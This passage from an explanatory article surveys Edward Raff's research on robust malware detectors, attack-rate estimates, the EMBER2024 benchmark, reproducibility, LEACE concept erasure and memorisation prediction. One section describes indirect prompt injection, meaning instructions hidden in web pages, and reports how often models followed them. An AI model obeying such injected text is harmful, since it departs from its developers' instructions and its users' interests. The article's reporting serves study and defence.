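*c<sub>n</sub>*(1 − *p*)(1 − *A*) + *c<sub>a</sub>p* = *c<sub>n</sub>*(1 − *p*)(1 − *A* + *z*) + *c<sub>a</sub>p*(1 − *A* + *z*).

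The left side is the expected cost per input of the ordinary model, which makes its usual share of errors on normal inputs and gets every attack wrong. The right side is the expected cost per input of the robust model, which errs slightly more often than the ordinary model on normal inputs, but no more often on attacks than on normal inputs.

If both kinds of error cost the same, the equation reduces to *z* = *pA*. With an accuracy of 95% and attacks making up 1% of inputs, a robust model can afford to lose 0.95 points, so it must be at least 94.05% accurate. Few robust models come that close. (The paper's own simplified equation for unequal costs is missing a *z*, but its result for equal costs is correct.)

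Now suppose that an error on an attack costs *k* times as much as an ordinary one. The same equation gives

*z* = *kpA* / (1 − *p* + *kp*).

For an ordinary model with 95% accuracy, the tolerable loss in percentage points is:

| Share of inputs that are attacks | *k* = 1 | *k* = 10 | *k* = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.95 | 8.7 | 47.7 |
| 0.01% | 0.0095 | 0.095 | 0.94 |

At 1% and *k* = 100, even a coin toss would cost less than the ordinary model, because it would classify half of the attacks correctly. The advice against robust models therefore depends heavily on the assumption of equal costs.

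Raff and colleagues acknowledge that equal costs are unrealistic and give the example of a loan approved in error. An honest borrower may return the money, voluntarily or under a court order, but a fraudster may already have moved it to a country that will not cooperate. They write that the costs can differ by orders of magnitude, which could make a robust model worthwhile.

Most of their other assumptions favour robust models. They assume that every attack on an ordinary model succeeds and that a robust model defeats every attack, apart from its usual errors. The equation also leaves out training, which they say can take 100 to more than 1,000 times as much computation for a robust model. The extra computation matters less for a detector that scans billions of files, because it is spread across all of them. Treating *p* as fixed, however, works against robust models, because attackers respond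 to what defenders do. Raff and colleagues expect attacks on models to eventually become the easiest way in if companies improve only their other defences, so they recommend robustness as a long-term goal.

The non-negative version of MalConv lowered accuracy by 4.7 points, from 94.1% to 89.4%. If a successful attack does as much harm as an ordinary error, that loss is worthwhile only if at least 5% of files are attacks of the kind this version stops. If a successful attack does 100 times as much harm, one file in about 1,900 is enough.

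Raff and colleagues also make exceptions to this advice. They say that governments and their suppliers, banks, and companies whose models go into other companies' products may need robust models now. The government exception covers the federal users of the group's own n-gram detector. In the only one of the eight cases that involved antivirus software, they concluded that robust methods were among the few workable defences, because anyone can get a copy of the product and study it.

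### How often attacks happen

In 2023, there was little evidence for estimating *p*. Six of the eight case studies were academic demonstrations or weaknesses that outsiders could have exploited but, as far as anyone knew, had not. A lack of reported attacks is only weak evidence that attacks are rare, since a victim may never notice a successful attack.

Raff and colleagues recommend that companies estimate an upper limit on *p* by checking a random sample of their model's predictions. If experts examine 3,000 inputs and find no attacks, the company can be about 95% confident that *p* is below 0.1%. This check is much harder for malware than for most data. An expert needs about ten hours per file, so checking 3,000 files could take 30,000 hours.

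Newer data mostly concern prompt injection, in which text given to a language model makes it depart from its developer's instructions. The text may be hidden in a web page the model reads. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026), Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues searched 1.2 billion web addresses from an October 2025 crawl and confirmed injected instructions on 9,676 pages, about eight per million. In 5,200 trials with 13 models, the models followed the injected instructions at most 8% of the time, and about 1% or less when they received the page with its structure intact.

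If eight per million were the attack rate for a model with 95% accuracy, an error on an attack would have to do about 1,300 times as much harm as an ordinary error to justify losing one point of accuracy. The ratio would be even higher if some attacks failed, since the equation assumes that every attack works. But the count is a poor substitute for *p*. Khodayari and colleagues searched for known phrases, so they would have missed unfamiliar wording, and a model that screens job applications sees very different text from a random sample of the web. Many of the instructions were also not malicious. Website operators had placed about 80% of them on their own sites, in some cases to protect their content or detect AI visitors. Google found a similar mixture in web pages from the same public archive. SecurityWeek reports that the results included pranks, attempts to influence search rankings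 and some malicious attacks.

Security specialists nevertheless consider prompt injection a serious threat. Coker (2026), in *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, reports that practitioners ranked it first for the third year running in a list from OWASP, a non-profit software security foundation. It would not have made the top ten based on recorded incidents alone. OWASP says few successful attacks reach public databases because companies work hard to stop them. Its main advice, which resembles that of Raff and colleagues, is to assume that attackers will sometimes fool the model and to limit what the model is allowed to do.

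Other recent sources show concern about attacks on AI systems but don't give a rate of attacks. Markovic's *Botnets, adversarial attacks and data poisoning top leaders' AI threat list* (2026) describes a PwC survey of 3,934 business and technology leaders, who felt less prepared for attacks on AI systems than for any other cyber threat. *Known Attacks and Their Impacts on AI Systems* (2026), from Japan's AI Safety Institute (AISI), describes such attacks as increasingly reported, but it draws partly on academic papers, which may describe attacks that nobody has used to cause harm.

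None of these sources measures how often malware authors deliberately target machine learning detectors. The challenge set in EMBER2024 shows that some malware initially gets past every antivirus product on VirusTotal, but a file can go undetected simply because it is new.

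## Benchmarks, reproducibility, language models and textbooks

Raff and his colleagues also studied how to tell whether a published result will hold up. They released a malware benchmark with a separate test on files that antivirus products had missed, and Raff spent years reimplementing other researchers' papers without their code. He and Stella Biderman of EleutherAI, a non-profit that builds open language models, studied what such models store and how to remove it. Raff also wrote two textbooks, one with Biderman and Drew Farris.

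### EMBER2024 and its challenge set

EMBER2024 contains 3,238,315 files that first appeared on VirusTotal between September 2023 and December 2024. They come in six formats: three kinds of Windows program (Win32, Win64 and .NET), Android apps, Linux programs and PDFs. The first 52 weeks form the training set and the last 12 the test set. Each week contributes 50,500 files, and Joyce and colleagues removed near-duplicates within each week.

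The team collected antivirus verdicts on every file within a day of its first appearance and again at least 90 days later. It labeled each file by applying its five-product rule to the later verdicts. The challenge set consists of the 6,315 files that no product flagged at first but that later met the standard for malware.

This rule labels malware as benign if every product still missed it at the second check, so a detector that recognised it would be marked wrong. The challenge files also come from all 64 weeks, so many are no newer than the training data.

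As a baseline, the team trained LightGBM, a standard program for building large sets of decision trees, without tuning, on features designed by experts. It caught 94.48% of the malware in the ordinary test at a false positive rate of 1%. The team then replaced the malicious test files with harder ones and kept the benign files. "New families" below refers to 75 malware families that appear in the test set but not in the training set. AUC and PR AUC are percentages.

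| Test | Malicious files | Benign files | AUC | PR AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 303,000 | 303,000 | 99.69 | 99.71 |
| New families | 2,709 | 303,000 | not given | 89.92 |
| Challenge set | 6,315 | 303,000 | 95.42 | 57.22 |

The high AUC of 95.42% means that a challenge file outscored 95.42% of the benign files on average. The other 4.58% come to about 13,900 benign files, more than twice the number of challenge files, so an analyst who worked down the list from the highest score would have to check many harmless programs to find most of the malware. PR AUC reflects this burden, but AUC would stay the same even if the test had ten times as many benign files of the same kind.

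PR AUC fell partly because malware is rarer in the challenge test, where it makes up 2% of the files instead of half. Rarity cannot explain most of the drop, because the new families were even rarer and the detector scored 89.92 on them. The challenge files are also harder to tell apart from benign ones. The detector put 4.58% of malicious-benign pairs in the wrong order, up from 0.31%.

AUC and PR AUC can rank detectors differently. On the Android challenge files, a detector trained only on Android apps had a higher AUC than one trained on all six formats (91.01 against 87.00) but a far lower PR AUC (23.74 against 76.44). This test had only 256 malicious files, so the exact figures are less certain than those for the whole set.

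The team could not release the original files. The download contains features, labels and file fingerprints, along with code that lets anyone with access to VirusTotal's interface fetch the originals. The download is enough to train a model like LightGBM, but testing a byte-based detector such as MalConv requires obtaining the original files.

Two papers at NeurIPS 2024, a leading machine learning conference, also dealt with data and benchmarks for analysing programs. *Assemblage*, by Liu, Saul and colleagues, describes a system that automatically builds programs from public source code and has produced about 890,000 Windows programs and 428,000 Linux ones. In *Is Function Similarity Over-Engineered?*, Saul, Liu and colleagues found that a simple model using only raw bytes matched or beat more elaborate methods at recognising similar functions in several tests.

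### Reimplementing 255 papers

Shared data and code let other researchers rerun an experiment, but they do not show whether the paper contains enough information to rebuild the method. Raff (2019), in *A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research*, tested this on 255 papers published between 1984 and 2017. He wrote his own code for each one, and excluded papers by people he knew well and any paper whose code he had seen before he had reproduced the method himself.

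Raff generally counted a paper as reproduced if his code confirmed at least 75% of its claims. If a paper claimed a 700-fold speedup and he measured a 300-fold one, he accepted that as the same order of magnitude. He reproduced 162 papers, or 63.5%.

He recorded 26 features of each paper, and ten of them had a statistically significant relationship with success. These are some of the largest differences:

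| Feature | Papers reproduced | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Needed one reading | 45 of 45 | 100% |
| Needed two or three readings | 70 of 78 | 90% |
| Needed four or five readings | 33 of 57 | 58% |
| Needed six or more readings | 14 of 75 | 19% |
| Authors answered his questions | 22 of 26 | 85% |
| Authors did not answer | 1 of 24 | 4% |
| Gave the method's settings | 138 of 192 | 72% |
| Did not give the settings | 21 of 55 | 38% |
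| Mainly experimental | 66 of 80 | 83% |
| Mainly theoretical | 31 of 84 | 37% |

Raff measured readability by the number of readings, which had the strongest relationship with successful reproduction. But this partly measures the outcome, because someone who cannot get a method to work will go back to the paper more often. The finding about settings is more useful to authors, since a paper either states them or doesn't. Papers with more tables were also more likely to be reproduced, and those with more equations per page were less likely.

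Pseudocode, an outline of an algorithm in a form close to program code, had a less obvious effect. Raff reproduced 73% of the papers that had none and 82% of those with very detailed pseudocode. He reproduced only 40% of those that gave a short list of steps, which often required him to refer back to other parts of the paper.

Neither the year of publication nor whether the authors had released their code made a significant difference. Raff concluded that machine learning either had no reproducibility crisis or had been in one for decades.

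The main objection to the study, which Raff raises himself, is that one person chose all the papers and made all the attempts. He picked many of the papers for JSAT, his machine learning library, and some described well-known algorithms that lecture notes also explained. He reproduced 27 of 28 papers on deep learning but none of the six on Bayesian methods or the four on fairness, and he warns that he was not an expert in every topic. The 63.5% is therefore his own success rate and a poor estimate for the field as a whole. The differences between kinds of paper may hold better for other people, but one person's results are not enough to tell.

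### Time and terminology

Some of Raff's successful reimplementations took years, the longest four and a half. Labelling papers only "reproducible" or "not reproducible" leaves out the time taken and treats a failure as final when more work might have succeeded. Raff reanalysed the data in *Research Reproducibility as a Survival Analysis* (2020) with a method that medical researchers use to study how long patients live. The event in this analysis is a successful reimplementation, and a paper he failed to reimplement is one for which the event has not happened yet.

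Raff had start and end dates for 90 of the 162 successful reproductions, taken from JSAT's public code history and his own records. The median time was 53.5 days, but a few papers took very long and raised the average to 218.8 days. He had no times for the failures, so he assigned each one the average. Using the median instead led to similar conclusions.

In the analysis, more readable papers tended to be reproduced sooner. At any given point, a paper that needed one reading was 4.46 times as likely as the baseline to be finished next, while a paper that needed six or more was 0.27 times as likely. The analysis also suggests that papers have taken longer to reproduce since 2005, which the 2019 study had not found. That trend is weak evidence of a crisis, because it appeared in a flexible model based on decision trees but not in a simpler model fitted to the same data. The times also count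 calendar days rather than hours of work, so Raff's job and other projects affected them. He estimates that repeating his eight-year effort with 125 people would take a thousand person-years.

Researchers also use "reproducible" for different things. Raff, Benaroch and colleagues (2024), in *What Do Machine Learning Researchers Mean by "Reproducible"?*, reviewed 101 papers and found eight separate topics under that name. Three of them concern repeating a result:

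- Repeatability: the original team gets the same result again with its own code and data.
- Reproducibility: another team gets it with the original code and data.
- Replicability: another team gets a consistent result with different code, different data or both.

The other five are how to choose between models, whether a method works on new data, the quality of labels, researchers' incentives, and whether a system keeps working as software changes. By these definitions, the 2019 study measured replicability, despite its title. Raff and colleagues found few other studies of that kind, probably because rewriting everything takes so much work. Choosing between models was the most common topic, at 19.8% of the papers.

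They also mention an error that malware researchers made for three decades, which was to adjust detectors to a target false positive rate in a way that leaked information from the test files. EMBER2024's detection rate of 94.48% at a 1% false positive rate calls for some care for this reason, since the team read it from a curve drawn on the test files. Someone using the detector has to set the threshold in advance and may get a different false positive rate.

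### Erasing a concept from a model's vectors

Raff and Biderman contributed to *LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023), a NeurIPS paper that presents a method for removing a chosen concept, such as gender, from a language model's internal representation of text. The paper lists Raff under Booz Allen and Biderman under both EleutherAI and Booz Allen. Belrose and Schneider-Joseph were at EleutherAI, and the other two authors were at Bar-Ilan University and ETH Zürich.

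A language model represents each piece of text as a vector, a list of numbers that changes from layer to layer. A linear classifier detects a concept in the vector by multiplying each number by a weight, adding the results and comparing the total with a threshold. This works when vectors for one class, such as plural nouns, have a different average from those for another, such as singular nouns.

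To apply LEACE, a researcher first collects vectors with known labels and calculates the average for each class. The method then rescales the vectors so that they vary equally in every direction and the directions are uncorrelated. In this rescaled space, it removes the direction along which the class averages differ, and finally it reverses the rescaling. For a concept with two classes, the whole operation on a vector *x* is

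*r*(*x*) = *x* − Σ<sup>1/2</sup>*P*Σ<sup>−1/2</sup>(*x* − *μ*),

where *μ* is the average of all the vectors, Σ is their covariance matrix (a table of how the numbers vary together) and *P* picks out the direction to remove.

The rescaling keeps the damage to other information small. Suppose a vector has just two numbers, *a* and *b*, and half the nouns are plural. On average, *a* is 1 for plural nouns and −1 for singular ones, while *b* is 0 for both. Suppose also that *a* and *b* each have a variance of 2 and a covariance of 1. The simplest way to hide the difference between plural and singular is to set *a* to zero, which makes the mean squared change to the vector 2. LEACE instead replaces *a* with its best linear prediction from *b*, which is *b*/2. This also gives both classes the same average, but the mean squared change is only 1.5.

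Once the averages are equal, any weighted sum of the numbers has the same average for both classes. Belrose and colleagues proved that no linear classifier can then detect the concept, in the sense that none can achieve a lower average loss than a constant guess. This holds for any convex loss, including the one used in logistic regression. They also proved that LEACE changes the vectors as little as possible for a method of its type.

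Erasing a concept once may not be enough, because later layers of the model are nonlinear and could make the concept readable again. So the team developed "concept scrubbing", which erases the concept at every layer.

The guarantee does not cover nonlinear classifiers. If a number is always 0 for one class and either −1 or 1 with equal probability for the other, both averages are 0, yet squaring the number separates the classes perfectly. The guarantee also holds only for the data used to calculate the averages, so new text may still reveal something about the class.

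He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, found a further limit that applies even to linear classifiers. They took vectors that image models had computed from chest X-rays and tried to hide whether a patient had a chest tube, while keeping the vectors useful for diagnosing a collapsed lung. Chest tubes treat that condition, so the two labels tend to occur together. After they applied LEACE, an attacker who looked at all patients together did worse at finding tubes than someone who knew only the diagnosis. But the attacker could still detect tubes among patients with the same diagnosis.

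He and colleagues proved that this conflict is unavoidable. When a sensitive label is associated with a useful one, no method can hide the sensitive label from linear classifiers both overall and within each group while keeping the linear signal for the useful label. Their version of LEACE makes the averages equal within each diagnosis group and recovers most of the lost diagnostic performance. It does not remove what can be inferred about the tube from the diagnosis, so the right version depends on what the recipient of the data is allowed to know.

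EleutherAI also warns that a variant of LEACE that uses each vector's true label during erasure can increase the information nonlinear classifiers can use, even though it removes the information linear classifiers can use. EleutherAI advises against training deep networks on the variant's output.

### Predicting what a model will memorise

Language models can repeat parts of their training text word for word, including personal details. A developer who knew in advance which texts a model would memorise could change the data or stop an expensive training run early. *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models* (Biderman, Prashanth and colleagues, NeurIPS 2023) tested two low-compute ways to predict this, one based on what a smaller model memorised and the other on what the large model had memorised partway through training. Biderman and Raff both listed Booz Allen as an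 affiliation, and most of their coauthors were at EleutherAI.

The team used Pythia, a family of EleutherAI models all trained on the same data in the same order. They counted a text as memorised if a model, given the text's first 32 tokens (words or pieces of words), produced the next 32 exactly.

Neither method worked well. The largest model, with 12 billion parameters, had memorised 95.6% of the texts that the smallest, with 70 million, had memorised, but these made up only 19.7% of everything the largest had memorised. Even a model with 6.9 billion parameters had not memorised about a fifth of the texts that the largest had. About a sixth of the way through training, the largest model had memorised only half of the early texts that it would have memorised by the end. A developer could therefore be fairly sure that a text would be memorised but could not rule it out, and protecting privacy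 requires ruling it out. An earlier draft reported much better results for the second method because of an error in the analysis code, which the team corrected.

Later work on the same models found signs of memorisation earlier in training. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) compared memorised texts with similar unmemorised ones. In a 1-billion-parameter model, prediction errors on the two groups began to diverge in the first 1% of training. Texts that occurred more than five times in the data were also subject to more interference from other training examples, which may explain why they had to be repeated before the model memorised them.

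This does not yet give developers a reliable warning. Eichin and colleagues studied 128 texts per model, half of them memorised, whereas a developer has to find a few memorised texts among many millions. They also could not confirm memorisation for 10–20% of the texts they sampled from the 2023 data, probably because of small numerical differences between computers. Requiring 32 exact tokens may be too strict for a stable definition of memorisation. *Position* (2026), which calls for more research on how models change during training, still lists predicting memorised texts as an open problem.

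### Two textbooks

*Inside Deep Learning* (2022) is for Python programmers who know some basic machine learning. Raff explains each method in words and equations and then implements it in PyTorch, a widely used software library. The first chapter, for instance, covers gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts a model's parameters in the direction that reduces its error. In mathematical form, one step is

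*θ*<sub>new</sub> = *θ* − *η*∇*f*(*θ*),

where *θ* stands for the parameters, *f* for the error and *η* for the size of the step. In code, PyTorch calculates the gradient ∇*f*(*θ*) automatically and the program subtracts a small multiple of it from the parameters.

The book is a broad course in deep learning, and the material most relevant to language models comes late in its 14 chapters. The first six chapters build up from simple networks to convolutional ones, which suit images, and recurrent ones, which process sequences step by step, then cover training techniques and common building blocks. The second part moves on to networks that learn without labels, object detection and image generation. Chapter 10 introduces attention, the mechanism at the centre of today's language models, and chapter 12 presents transformers as one of several alternatives to recurrent networks.

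*How Large Language Models Work* (2025) starts with those models and requires no background in machine learning. Raff wrote it with Biderman and Drew (Andrew) Farris, who had joined him in arguing against robust models. After an overview, one chapter explains how software splits text into tokens, and the next explains how a transformer turns them into output. The following chapters cover training, constraining a model's behaviour, and uses beyond ordinary language. The last three cover misconceptions and limits, the design of products that use language models, and ethics.
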